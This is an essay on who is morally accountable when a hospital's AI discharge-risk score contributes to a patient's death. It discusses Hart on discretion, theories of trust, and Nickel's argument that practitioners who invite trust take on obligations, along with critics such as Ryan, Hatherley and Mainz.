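# Who is morally accountable when discretion given to an AI system fails

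## Discretion, trust and responsibility

Hospitals, courts and other institutions now use AI systems for questions that professionals used to settle by judgement, such as whether a patient is well enough to go home or a prisoner is safe to release. When a system's bad answer harms someone, people look for someone to hold accountable, meaning someone who must answer for the failure and who, if at fault, deserves blame or should make amends. Philosophers have argued for about two decades over whether the people who design and deploy these systems are accountable in this sense. Their arguments draw on older work about discretion, trust and what makes blame fair.

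### The discharge case

A company designs software that uses hospital records to estimate a patient's risk of dying or needing readmission within 30 days of going home. A hospital buys the software, connects it to its record system and shows the result to ward staff as a colour. A clinician is unsure whether to send home an elderly woman recovering from pneumonia. Her fever has gone, but she is frail and lives alone. Her score is green, for low risk. He sends her home, and she dies there four days later.

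The case is hypothetical, but this type of software is familiar. In *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, Nickel (2022) discusses tools that show clinicians a patient's percentage chance of readmission within 30 days, or that sort patients by colour and by labels such as "high" and "moderate".

The people who designed the score at the company and deployed it at the hospital are AI practitioners, meaning professionals who design, build, deploy or maintain AI systems for practical use. The clinician is the user, and the patient is the person affected. The practitioners and the clinician can each blame someone else for the death. The engineers never met the patient, the hospital's managers did not build the model, and the clinician relied on a tool his employer had given him. Nickel thinks that practitioners who invite a clinician's trust take on moral obligations to him. Other philosophers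 think that a death like this one can leave a responsibility gap, in which blame seems called for but nobody qualifies for it. To weigh these views, it helps to know what the clinician handed over when he relied on the colour.

### Discretion

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart analysed discretion in a talk to Harvard law professors in November 1956. The written version, *Discretion* (2013), went unpublished for more than half a century, until it turned up in the archived files of two of his colleagues. Shaw explains in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* (2013) that Hart placed discretion between whim and the application of a clear rule. Someone who chooses a martini over a sherry because she likes it better exercises no discretion, since she offers no principle to defend the choice. Someone who needs to sharpen a pencil and takes the only knife from a drawer of spoons and forks exercises none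 either, because no other choice would have been sensible.

Hart's example of genuine discretion was a young hostess deciding whether to put out the old silver knives for her first dinner party. The knives are beautiful but heavy and blunt, some guests may find them showy, and one guest is an elderly judge with shaky hands. No rule ranks the look of the table against the comfort of the guests, and she cannot be sure how the evening would go either way. So she weighs the considerations, asks an older woman with more experience, and decides. Hart thought it better to call such a choice "wise" or "sound" than "right".

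The clinician's question is of this sort. He wants the patient to be safe, but a longer stay has dangers of its own, she would rather be at home, and somebody else needs the bed. Hart thought better rules could spare him this problem only up to a point, because people who write rules do not know every fact that will turn up later and have not settled what they want in situations they never imagined. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly keeps out cars, but whoever wrote it probably never thought about a child's electric toy car, and so never decided how much quiet to give up for the child's fun. A hospital rule to discharge anyone who had gone 24 hours without a fever would run into the same difficulty with a patient who had no fever but nobody at home to look after them.

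Hart called discretion "tacit" when someone applying a rule finds that it leaves the answer open, and "express" when the rule-maker grants it from the start. Dajović, in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*, counts broad legal standards such as "due care" as grants of express discretion. A policy of discharging patients "when clinically appropriate" would be another.

Even the broadest standard excludes some answers. In *The Model of Rules* (1967), Ronald Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because there is a ring around it. Dajović borrows another of Dworkin's examples, a sergeant ordered to pick three experienced soldiers for a scouting mission. The sergeant cannot defend choosing three novices. But if the platoon has more than three experienced soldiers, the order does not specify which to take, and he has to consider who knows the terrain or who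 is fit that day. Dworkin thought, as Nickel notes, that principles and policies fill the hole for judges, and that these require legal judgement of their own.

Discretionary authority is the authority to decide a limited question that no rule settles in advance. A clinician who relies on the software's colour rating lets it decide how risky it is to send a patient home, but not which drugs the patient takes with her.

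Hart also distinguished two ways the hostess can defend her choice. She can retrace how she reached it, which he called justification, or point out that the dinner went well, which he called vindication by results. A decision can be justified and still turn out badly. Suppose one in a hundred patients with a green score dies within 30 days, and everyone on the ward knows this and accepts it as reasonable. A hospital that sends home a thousand such patients should expect about ten deaths, and no single one of these deaths would show that anybody had designed or used the score badly.

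### Advising, recommending and deciding

How much discretion moves to the software depends on what it outputs and how the hospital uses that output. A screen that shows a 6 per cent risk of readmission gives advice on a question of fact. The clinician still has to judge how much risk is acceptable and what would justify taking it. A green label for low-risk patients goes further, because somebody chose the cut-off for low risk, and that choice already weighs danger against other considerations. If the screen shows "discharge", the software recommends the whole decision, and the clinician can only accept or reject it. If the hospital automatically sends home every patient labelled green, the software decides, and the clinician has no discretion over those discharges.

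This scale measures formal power, so it can make the user look freer than he is. Nickel observes that even where professionals may override a recommendation, it can strongly influence which judgements they and their institution find reasonable. On a ward, for example, a clinician may have to explain himself if he keeps a green patient in, but probably won't if he discharges her. Clinicians sometimes also start from an automated diagnosis and correct it too little. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust automated output even when one's own judgement should cast doubt on it.

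The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) discusses the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 passengers after its crew mistook the plane for an attacking military aircraft. The cruiser carried Aegis, a system that tracks and targets threats automatically. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they assumed that Aegis gave it information they lacked. They deferred to the system even though nobody had given it any authority over their ships.

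Clinicians have a good reason to defer to software that makes fewer mistakes than they do on a narrow question, even if they cannot see how it works. A score can also widen their discretion, for instance by giving them grounds to offer extra care to patients they would otherwise have had to turn away.

### Trust and reliance

A clinician who goes by the score may trust it or merely rely on it, and philosophers distinguish the two. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will behave a certain way, without thinking that anyone is obliged to make it do so. A man who plans his walk around a dry spell relies on the weather, and if it rains he is disappointed, but nobody has wronged him.

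Annette Baier starts *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) from the fact that people cannot guard everything they care about, so they have to leave some of it with others. She wrote that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most later writers for overlooking "let down" and treating every breach of trust as a betrayal. The distinction matters in a hospital, where a careless engineer who wished nobody any harm has not obviously betrayed the clinician but may well have let him down.

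In *Trust*, a later set of lectures, Baier described people who trust as willing to give others "discretionary powers in matters of concern to us" because they believe in the others' goodwill and competence. But the more discretion someone has, the harder it is to tell when they have overstepped it.

Katherine Hawley's 2014 account of trust is based on commitment instead of goodwill. On this account, we trust someone to do something when we believe she has a commitment to do it and rely on her to meet it, and we distrust her when we believe she has the commitment but don't rely on her. Neither attitude makes sense without a commitment, so a clinician who ignores his horoscope when planning discharges need not distrust the astrologer. Nickel, citing Hawley, notes that these commitments are often implicit or ascribed to the trusted party by other people. It is therefore at least an open question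 whether the company that sold the discharge score has a commitment to the clinician, even though nobody there promised him anything.

Baier and Hawley both distinguish what people predict from what they hold others to. A nurse may predict that the score will go wrong at weekends, when laboratory results come in late, and still hold that a tool for discharge decisions ought to work then. This second attitude is a normative expectation, and it persists even when she learns that the tool performs badly. If the tool fails, the expectation gives her grounds for complaint, whereas a failed prediction would only give her grounds to revise her forecast.

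### Kinds of responsibility

A complaint must be directed at someone, but calling a person "responsible" can mean several things. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, distinguishes the main senses with a laboratory example. A fly gets into a scientist's eye, she stumbles, and the glass tube she is carrying breaks and releases a poison that kills her colleagues. She is causally responsible because her actions contributed to their deaths. If she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, she is morally responsible too, and others may rightly condemn or punish her. In both cases she has a role responsibility, a duty that comes with her position, to check her tubes for cracks and keep the room sealed.

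In the discharge case, the engineers, the managers and the clinician all have some causal responsibility, and so does the software, if a red score would have kept the patient in hospital. Role responsibilities differ from one party to another. The clinician has a duty to examine his patient, for example, and the hospital has a duty to check that a score developed elsewhere works on the people it treats.

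Moral responsibility for something that has already gone wrong divides further into answerability and blameworthiness, because people can want an explanation from someone they do not blame. A person is answerable if she owes others, above all those who suffered the harm, her reasons and an acknowledgement of her part in it. The hospital is answerable to the patient's daughter if it owes her a reply when she asks why it let a colour count for so much. To be blameworthy, a person must also have done wrong with enough control and knowledge and without an excuse. An engineer would meet these conditions if she knew that the score was unreliable for frail patients living alone, could have warned the hospital, and had no excuse for keeping quiet.

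Legal liability is also a separate question, because it depends on the law of the jurisdiction. A court might order the company to compensate the family even if no individual there deserved blame, or it might find no grounds for a claim against an engineer who did deserve blame.

Writers do not use the word "responsibility" uniformly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that moral responsibility sometimes overlaps with accountability, liability and blameworthiness, and that people use the term both for what someone ought to do in the future and for who was at fault in the past. Two philosophers who disagree about whether a designer is "responsible" may therefore be answering different questions.

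### When blame is fitting

There is more agreement about what blame requires. According to the encyclopedia, most analyses share three conditions. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it. She must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences of her action. She must also have acted freely, without outside forces determining what she did. All three conditions presuppose a moral agent, a being that can recognise moral reasons and act on them.

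Causal involvement is a loose requirement. In the handbook chapter, someone who orders a killing counts as involved in it, although another person carries it out. The requirements of control and knowledge are harder to meet in the discharge case, because different people had them at different times. The clinician could have kept the patient in, but suppose he did not know how badly the score performed for people like her. The engineers could have found this out when they tested the model a year earlier, but they could do nothing on the afternoon of the discharge. Real users can be as uninformed as the clinician. Judges in several American states have used risk scores in parole and sentencing decisions without fully understanding how they were calculated, partly because the algorithm was proprietary.

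How far ignorance excuses someone depends on what she could reasonably have found out, and that changes as a profession learns from its accidents. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an experimental "worm", a program that copies itself, onto the internet and lost control of it when it multiplied much faster than he had expected. Few people had experience with worms at the time, and the computer scientist Batya Friedman asked in 1990 whether he had been negligent. A programmer who gave the same explanation today would get little sympathy.

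Justifications, excuses and exemptions are different grounds for resisting blame. Someone who offers a justification denies having done wrong. The clinician might argue that sending the patient home was the sound decision, given the dangers of a longer stay and the evidence he had, even though she died. Someone who offers an excuse admits the wrong but claims to have lacked control or knowledge. The clinician might admit that he should have asked who would look after her at home, but add that he was covering two wards that day and that nobody had told him the score did not take this into account. An exemption depends on the kind of being involved, regardless of what it did. People do not blame a dog for knocking over a vase with its tail, and if software cannot recognise moral reasons, the discharge score is exempt too, however badly it performed.

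## The view that inviting trust obliges practitioners

If the discharge score is exempt from blame, a complaint about the patient's death has to go to people. In his 2022 paper on medical AI, Nickel argues that it should go to the practitioners because they invited the clinician's trust, even though they never met the clinician or promised him anything.

### The argument in five steps

1. A user trusts a system when she is disposed to give it discretionary authority over questions of practical importance, because she expects that it will perform well and also holds that it ought to.
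2. It is reasonable to hold a system to this, because it has a function and because it presents its outputs as true.
3. Practitioners invite the user's trust through the claims they make for the system and through the design of its interface.
4. When the user accepts the invitation, some of her authority passes to the system, and taking over authority in this way brings an obligation to do what the role requires.
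5. A system cannot owe anybody anything. Nickel calls it "the object, but not the bearer, of a moral obligation". The practitioners bear the obligation, and they owe it to the user.

Trusting the score in this sense requires both giving it authority and having expectations of it. A clinician who follows the score only because he has nobody to ask gives it authority without trusting it. A clinician who thinks the score works, and ought to, but never consults it does not trust it either. The definition leaves out goodwill, which many philosophers require. Nickel defends the omission on pragmatic grounds. He thinks we should define trust by what the concept helps us explain, and he points out that people already speak of trusting animals, institutions and themselves. PhilPeople lists a 2025 chapter in which he considers the same type of argument for fitness monitors, that the concept of trust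 in technology helps explain why and how people rely on them.

The definition of trust affects who is to blame. Ferrario and colleagues had proposed a less demanding definition, under which a physician trusts a system when she relies on it without checking it further. Nickel objects that this physician does not hold the system to any standard, so if her trust turns out badly "she has only herself to blame".

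On Nickel's account, the user's normative expectation comes partly from what the system is for. A tool for supporting discharges from a ward ought to predict deaths and readmissions among the ward's patients reasonably well. Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, thinks this is too weak to support talk of trust. He writes that automatic pencil sharpeners ought to work too, and it does not follow that anyone trusts them. Nickel can reply that nobody gives a pencil sharpener authority over a question. But the example still raises a doubt about what trust adds to the makers' obligations. The maker of a sharpener owes buyers a product that works and does not injure them, and the makers of the discharge tool would owe hospitals at least that much even if no clinician trusted it.

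Nickel argues that trust adds a specific obligation to the general ones that come with any new care technology. Someone can meet the general obligations and still breach the specific one, as in a case he mentions where managers use a clinical tool to compare the performance of the clinicians who work with it. Suppose the discharge score predicts well and no patient comes to harm, but the hospital quietly counts how often each clinician overrides it and uses the count in staff appraisals. There is nothing wrong with the score as a medical product. The clinician still has a complaint, because he relied on the score for a judgment about his patients and never agreed to its being used to assess him.

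Inviting trust, in Nickel's sense, means using cues that prompt social, emotional or normative responses and so dispose a person to rely on a system. He quotes an article for programmers and IT managers in which Siau and Wang recommend presenting an AI system as a humanoid or a loyal pet, because this makes it easier for people to start trusting it. The discharge score could invite trust without such a persona. Displaying it in a reassuring green at the top of the patient's record would plausibly count, and so would a training session in which a manager tells staff they can depend on the score.

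The argument depends on the invitation, because people cannot usually create obligations for others just by relying on them. De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, retell Hawley's example of a colleague who often brings too much lunch and gives away the leftovers. A coworker who comes to count on them has no complaint if she stops, because she never committed herself to feeding him. Likewise, a clinician's expectations bind practitioners only if the practitioners have committed themselves in some way, and inviting trust looks like a way of doing so. The company is bound if it sold its score as a guide to discharge. If it sold the score for planning follow-up phone calls and the ward decided on its own to use it for discharges, the company made no such commitment, but the hospital did if its managers encouraged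 the new use.

### Who stands behind a green label

Besides function, Nickel appeals to norms of assertion, the standards people hold a speaker to when she states something as fact. A doctor who tells a colleague that a patient is low risk commits herself to this being true, or at least to having good grounds for it. If she never opened the notes, her colleague can complain even if the patient does well. Nickel thinks users apply similar standards to software that presents a risk estimate or classifies the parts of a scan. He cites research in which people judged artificial speech for competence and dishonesty much as they judge human speech, but notes that people use different rules of thumb to evaluate what an algorithm tells them.

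When a machine makes a statement, it is hard to say who has asserted it. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, imagined a coffee retailer that pays the engineers of a car navigation system to misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. He argued that these directions are insincere, even though the machine has no intentions, because the designers knew its purpose and deliberately made it fall short. Yet he found it absurd to hold a computer accountable for what it asserts, and suggested treating it as a proxy. Similarly, a father might send his eight-year-old daughter to buy wholewheat flour without knowing the brands or the price. She settles the details, but he has to answer if anyone asks why they bought that flour.

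In 2013 Nickel thought that law and convention would partly settle who is responsible for a machine's speech, and that without them nobody might be. In his later, more ambitious account, practitioners who invite trust take on the obligation whether or not any law assigns it to them.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that machines assert anything. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something makes the speaker responsible for defending it. Brandom describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" when it sees something red. The squawk is good evidence that something red is nearby, but the parrot has made no claim and cannot answer for one. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawk and can justify a belief or an action only if a person vouches for them. Usually a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator has done so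 before the user sees the machine, so nobody notices the need. But if the clinician believes the score because he has watched its record for years, he is the one responsible for the belief.

This reaches much the same conclusion as Nickel's account by a different argument, since both require a person to vouch for the output. *The Testimony Gap* also raises the worry, which applies to Nickel's account too, that people who want to rely on a machine may hold someone responsible for claims he never made or could not check. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* is more pessimistic about proxies. It argues that assertions, promises and orders always create commitments between particular parties, and that treating a chatbot as somebody's proxy does not fill the gap left when the chatbot cannot hold the commitment itself.

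It is easier to treat the discharge score as the company's own statement than a chatbot's output, because the company decided in advance what "green" means and where the cut-off lies, whereas nobody at a chatbot's developer decides on each sentence it produces. It is harder than with a thermometer, whose designer can work out what it will show at any temperature, because nobody at the company ever considered this particular patient. The company can therefore vouch for the method that rated her green, but it is hard to argue that the company told the clinician anything about her. Nickel's view does not depend on that claim. He says the same expectations arise if we regard the software as an instrument, and a risk score's function already explains most of them.

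### Trusting people through a system

Nickel leaves open whether trust in a system is ultimately trust in people. To show that it could be, he sketches a reductive view, on which we can restate the moral content of "the clinician trusts the score" as claims about the people and institutions behind the score. Hatherley replies that if the restatement works, the clinician only relies on the score and trusts its developers. The developers have the same obligations on either description, so the difference matters little for accountability. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise describes people trusting AI in a "derived sense", through those who designed, developed or tested it. It adds that this raises the question of what to expect of developers, including whether they should take some responsibility when trust in their technology appears to have been betrayed.

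One difficulty for the reductive view is that clinicians do not know the practitioners. Nickel compares the practitioners to couriers. Someone stuck at home in quarantine orders many things online and comes to trust whoever delivers to the building, without ever seeing a courier or knowing whether there is one or several. The example does show that people can trust someone they don't know. In other respects, though, a courier is closer to the customer than an engineer is to the clinician. The courier has the parcel and an address, and he acts on the day the customer relies on him. The engineer finished her work a year earlier and knew nothing about the patient or the ward.

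The other difficulty is that the clinician relies on what the software produces, not on anything its makers produce from day to day. Nickel points out that good engineers can build a bad system, and vice versa. His earlier book chapter, *Trust in engineering*, considers comparing engineers to the director and author of a play, who stay off stage but take most of the criticism for the performance. He objects that users do not rely on the engineer for the performance they need, and that the comparison gives no reason to single out automation, since engineers have the same role in making buses and bannisters.

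The 2022 paper deals with both problems. The clinician has attitudes towards both the score and the people behind it, and he trusts the people through the score. Banisters are excluded because they have no discretion over anything. Nickel now compares the people behind the score to a composer, whom listeners come to judge through the music even if they do not know the composer's name. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, but it does leave room for deployers, since an orchestra can ruin a good piece just as a hospital can ruin a good scoring system by feeding it late laboratory results. However, a listener who is bored by a symphony has no claim against the composer. The comparison therefore explains how an attitude can pass through a work to its maker, but not how the maker comes to have obligations to anyone.

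A father sending his child to buy flour is a better comparison than either of the others. He passes some discretion to her and the shopkeeper deals only with her, but he is still accountable for what she buys. He can also ask her afterwards why she chose a particular bag, whereas some engineers cannot find out why their software made a choice.

Each of these comparisons involves individuals. De Proost and Pozzi think the literature has neglected the institutions in which medical AI mediates trust. They extend Hawley's idea of commitment to those institutions, although Hawley limited it to relations between people. Their extension fits the discharge case. The clinician has probably never thought about the engineers, but he assumes his hospital would not put a useless colour on his screen. The hospital's commitment also continues after the manager who bought the software leaves.

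### Four questions for the discharge score

Nickel offers four questions for deciding whether trust in a system is well placed. The answers help to show whether the clinician should have trusted the score, and also who let him down.

The clinician should first ask what question he is using the score to answer. He wants to know whether this woman would be better off at home than on the ward, but the score estimates only the risk of death or readmission. Other tools are designed for related questions, such as which intervention would do most to prevent a readmission, but that is not his question either. The score also combines deaths and readmissions, so he cannot tell from a green label how much of the remaining risk is a risk of dying.

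There must also be good reasons for using the score to answer its question. The main one is that it makes fewer mistakes than the clinician. This has to be true for patients like this one, because a score that beats clinicians on average may do worse than them with frail people who live alone. Nickel also accepts practical reasons, such as lower costs, more consistent decisions between doctors, and easier research into which treatments work. These may justify a hospital in buying the score, but they aren't evidence that a patient scored green is safe.

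The clinician must also have access to the reasons, whether through training, the hospital's technology coordinator or his own experience of the score. Nickel warns against confusing these reasons with explanations of particular outputs. A note on the screen might explain that a patient is green because her temperature and blood pressure are normal, but the clinician would need other evidence, such as the score's results on last year's patients, to judge whether it deserves authority over discharges.

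Nickel calls trust unsound when a system serves another purpose that the user does not know about and would not endorse. The hidden count of overrides is one example. Another would be a cut-off that managers chose in order to free a certain number of beds each week. Nickel's earlier chapter proposed a test that covers this second case. A user's trust is warranted only if, after learning the reasons that influenced the system, he would still accept them as relevant and strong enough given his own interests. A clinician who cares about his patient would not accept the number of beds as a reason for calling her low risk. Nickel concludes that designers have a duty not to deceive users about the grounds for trust, and perhaps a further duty to give them the information they need to judge it.

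Finally, practitioners have to limit the score's authority. One danger is function creep, the use of data or tools for a purpose other than their original one. The score might have started as a way to choose which patients get a phone call after discharge, where a wrong green label means somebody misses a call. If the ward then starts discharging patients by it, the same error rate can lead to deaths. Another danger is automation bias, which occurs if a clinician lets the green label outweigh their own worry that nobody will be at home to notice if the woman gets worse. A third is deskilling, the loss of abilities that need practice. After ten years of green labels, a ward may have few doctors who can judge frailty without one. If a patient then dies and nobody can tell why the score rated her as it did, the doctors will learn little from her death.

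Nickel thinks practitioners owe it to clinicians to address these dangers, but he also expects clinicians to think critically about how much authority they allow a system. A hospital that hid the override count would clearly have wronged its staff. Responsibility for the clinician's neglect of his own worry is harder to assign, because the screen's design may have encouraged it and he could still have resisted.

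### What practitioners owe the patient

On Nickel's account, the practitioners owe their obligation to the clinician because his authority passed to the system. This can seem backwards, since it was the patient who died. Similarly, a builder who puts up an unsafe balcony lets down the landlord who hired him, but a tenant who falls from it has a more serious complaint.

When discussing what question a system answers, Nickel writes that practitioners who foster a clinician's expectations commit themselves to due care towards both clinician and patient. A system must also do its job without undercutting fairness or well-being, and the well-being at stake is mostly the patient's. Engineers' professional codes, which he discusses in *Trust in engineering*, already commit them to avoiding harm to the public. So the clinician's claim is in addition to the patient's.

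However, trust does not explain the patient's claim, because she gave the score no authority and may not have known it existed. Suppose an engineer had told the clinician plainly that the score fails for frail people living alone, and he had used it anyway. The clinician could hardly say that the engineer had let him down, but the patient's family might still ask why the software showed a colour for people it could not assess.

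The account is harder to apply if the hospital automatically discharges every patient marked green. No clinician then hands over authority case by case, so practitioners have no clinician to owe the special obligation to, even though the software has more power over patients than before. Nickel could say that the hospital is the one trusting the score, but the hospital also deploys it and would then owe the obligation partly to itself. Practitioners' accountability would therefore rest almost entirely on the ordinary duty not to harm patients.

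### Disclaimers and compulsory use

If the obligation comes from inviting trust, practitioners might try to escape it by not inviting trust. The company could print under every colour that the score is for information only and that the clinician remains responsible for the decision. Nickel imagined a similar manoeuvre in 2013, in which an airline's automated ticket seller misses a recent price rise and the airline claims that the sales do not bind it because they did not reflect its intentions.

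Such a general disclaimer is weak because practitioners invite trust through everything they do. If the company advertises the score as a safe way to shorten hospital stays and displays it in large green letters, a line of small print does not withdraw the invitation. De Proost and Pozzi point out that on Hawley's account some commitments come with a role or a social convention, and that a person does not escape a commitment merely by not intending to keep it. A company that sells clinical software may have such a role. Similarly, Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues that telling patients a hospital uses AI does not lower the standard of accuracy and reliability that the AI has to meet.

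An honest, specific warning does reduce what the company is answerable for. If the screen shows a warning that nobody has tested the score on patients over 85 who live alone, a clinician who sees it before deciding can no longer reasonably expect the score to work for them. The company's obligation for all other patients is unchanged. If the hospital removes the warning to keep the display tidy, the hospital is the one inviting clinicians to use the score for the untested group.

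Compelled use is a harder problem for Nickel's view than disclaimers are. He says that someone who gives a system authority only because there is no better option does not trust it. Many users are in that position. The Bioethics Today article describes automated warnings, built into the medical record, that flag patients at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Typically neither patients nor clinicians can opt out of them. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) treats trust in AI as a set of indirect relationships between users and the people who develop, deploy and regulate a system. It observes that users often have little choice, voice or recourse, and objects that they then face moral demands while the powerful commit themselves to nothing.

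Taken literally, Nickel's definition would let a hospital shed its trust-based obligations by making the score compulsory, which cannot be right. He could partly reply by pointing to his claim that practitioners create commitments by inviting trust, since an invitation can bind the person who makes it even if the other party has mixed feelings about accepting. But ordering clinicians to use the score barely counts as inviting their trust. It seems better to say that a hospital owes its clinicians a working tool because it has taken away their choice, whether or not they trust the tool. This goes beyond Nickel's argument, since it bases the obligation on the hospital's power over its staff.

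### When a careful practitioner's system fails

Suppose the company tested the score thoroughly and reported its errors honestly, and the hospital checked it on its own patients before using it, but the woman still gets a green label and dies. Nickel writes that practitioners must, other things equal, ensure that a system carries out its function. "Ensure" can be read in two ways, and neither makes a careful engineer blameworthy. If it means that practitioners must bring about the result, they have broken their obligation whenever the system falls short, but they may have a good excuse. If it means that they must take every reasonable care, they have kept their obligation here and need no excuse.

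Nickel expects a system only to do a decent job. If a ward has accepted one death in a hundred green patients, nobody has broken an obligation merely because one of them dies. The difficulty remains when the score does worse than the practitioners led clinicians to expect, and the practitioners could not have known. For example, a nursing home might open nearby, the hospital might begin to admit frailer patients, and three in a hundred green patients might die before anyone has enough data to notice. The clinician then has grounds for complaint because his normative expectation was not met, but he may be unable to find anyone to blame.

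Even when somebody has been careless, we cannot use this account to work out who. The clinician trusts whoever designed and deployed the score, just as the customer trusts whoever delivers the parcels. In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel describes how responsibility for such failures has spread out over the past century. When the first Quebec Bridge collapsed in 1907 and killed dozens of workers, blame fell largely on one consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper. He had taken an established type of bridge beyond its earlier limits without enough testing, and he was out of touch with the people on site who could see the structure straining. After the Genoa bridge collapse and Volkswagen's diesel scandal, the public also lost trust in companies and government oversight bodies. The discharge score is more like these recent cases, because the engineers chose the data, a manager chose the cut-off, and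 someone else at the hospital was supposed to watch the results.

Nickel maintains that describing AI in terms of trust need not create a responsibility gap. In a note he adds that the number of people who design, deploy and maintain a system explains such gaps better than confusion about trust does. This is a fair defence against critics such as Ryan, who think that talk of trusting AI shifts responsibility away from its makers. But gaps may still occur for other reasons, and Nickel's account offers no way to close those.

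The account's strongest point here is that it supplies the obligation that blame requires. Without one, it is hard to explain what an engineer does wrong by keeping quiet about poor test results when nobody has asked her for them. If she has helped to invite the clinician's trust, her silence wrongs him, and we can then ask whether she had the knowledge and control that blame also requires. The obligation might also remain after a failure that was nobody's fault. Practitioners who could not have prevented the death could still owe the clinician an explanation of what happened and a corrected score. Nickel does not develop this, and whether people must answer for harm without being at fault is a separate dispute. He says only that blame may be apt when practitioners have advertised a system as reliable for some purpose and it is not. That covers a company that oversold its score, but leaves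 open whether blame is apt for one that described its score honestly and whose careful tests missed a weakness.

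## Whether the AI itself can be trusted, obligated or blamed

Nickel holds that a clinician can trust the discharge score even though it can't have obligations to him. Sceptics reply that if the score has no obligations to him, he can rely on it but not trust it. Other philosophers agree that he can trust the score, but argue that software does have obligations of a kind. The dispute matters for accountability because anything that can have obligations seems open to blame when it fails to meet them.

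### Reliance without trust

In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that people should be able to trust both AI technology and the organisations behind it. Ryan (2020) accepts that people can trust the organisations, but argues in *In AI We Trust* that they cannot trust the technology.

Ryan compares three theories of trust. On all of them, trusting someone means being confident that they will do something, believing they can do it, and being vulnerable if they don't. These conditions can hold when the trusted party is software. Affective theories add that the trusted party must act from goodwill. Normative theories add that it must have a commitment and be open to blame for breaking it. Ryan thinks software fails both tests, because nothing matters to it and it cannot be responsible for anything. Rational theories treat trust as a prediction from past behaviour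 and add no further test, so the discharge score passes, but Ryan thinks these theories describe only reliance. He borrows Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. If they know this, they can rely on him and be disappointed by him, but he cannot betray their trust, because they never trusted him.

Ryan finds the same contrast in a story by Herman Tavani about a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. The passenger's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, and the robot refuses to drive through a red light. The passenger feels let down, but Tavani admits that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, since its programming left it no alternative. Ryan concludes that the passenger is merely disappointed. This leaves out Baier's middle case, in which someone lets a person down without betraying him. The passenger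 may have that complaint against the manufacturer, if it sold him a car that could not deal with emergencies.

Ryan mainly worries that calling AI trustworthy lets its makers disown their part in what it does. If a self-driving car crashes because its software made a bad decision, he thinks it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility by saying the car was autonomous. He says the same about systems that learn to behave in ways their developers didn't expect. He considers the objection that holding companies responsible would make them more cautious and slow progress, and replies that they should be more cautious if it keeps people safe.

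Nickel also blames people rather than software, so he and Ryan disagree mainly about whether using the word "trust" for AI obscures people's responsibility. That is partly an empirical question, and surveys find that people put some blame on machines. But trusting one party does not generally release another from responsibility. A hospital must still train a nurse whom patients trust, just as the company must still test the score that a clinician trusts.

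*Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley's version of the sceptical argument, compares a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday with a man in chronic pain who trusts the doctor who has treated him for 15 years. Both predict what someone will do, but only the patient can expect it as something the doctor is obliged to do. Hatherley argues that software cannot have this obligation because nobody could sensibly blame it. After a fatal misdiagnosis, people would hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible. Trusting an AI system, he writes, "generates a moral responsibility on behalf of seemingly anyone but the AI system". Hatherley nearly concedes Nickel's conclusion here but draws a different lesson from it.

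He argues that if software becomes more accurate than clinicians, they will have a duty to defer to it, and patients who thought they were trusting a doctor will depend on something that has no concern for them. In the discharge case, the woman trusts the clinician to decide whether she is well enough to leave. If the clinician must follow the colour, he can still be kind to her and explain what it means, but her safety no longer depends on his judgement.

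Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, makes three objections to Hatherley:

- Mark Coeckelbergh has a theory of trust between agents, as opposed to persons, on which an artificial agent is trustworthy if people believe it will do what it is supposed to do. Medical AI can pass this test.
- Even if that theory is wrong, it hardly matters, because what people mostly want from medical AI is accurate and consistent results. Mainz compares the complaint that AI is untrustworthy to complaining that a vintage sports car does not love its owner back.
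- Trust does not by itself create obligations. Mainz imagines a doctor and patient who are both Jehovah's Witnesses. The patient will survive surgery only if he receives blood from his daughter. He refuses, and he trusts the doctor not to tell his wife, an atheist, that this was possible. The doctor welcomes his trust and stays silent, and the patient dies. Mainz finds it implausible that the doctor had a moral obligation to keep the secret.

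The sports car comparison works better for a patient choosing care than for a family whose relative has died. The patient may reasonably prefer a more accurate machine to a careful doctor. But the family want to know who owes them an answer, and the machine's accuracy does not determine who that is.

The blood transfusion case is less decisive than Mainz suggests. Many people think doctors have a moral duty of confidentiality as well as a legal one, and even those who would tell the wife may think the doctor had an obligation that was outweighed. Mainz's general point is still plausible, but it does not undermine Nickel's argument, which rests on the practitioners' invitation. Mainz quotes Paul Faulkner's view that what a trusted person should do depends on "how things are in the world", which includes whether a company has advertised its score as a guide to discharge.

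The way people talk about trust poses a further difficulty for sceptics. In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Al argues against applying trust to AI but acknowledges that some people do experience trust in it, and that people also trust animals and institutions. Experts on health-care AI, in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, agreed to define trust as giving a system discretionary power over a specific task, and agreed that trusting makes a person vulnerable to betrayal. Ryan would object that software cannot betray anyone. *Intentional machines* (2022) defends trust in medical AI by pointing to the human intentions a system carries, which suggests that any betrayal would come from the people who had them.

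### Trust as not checking

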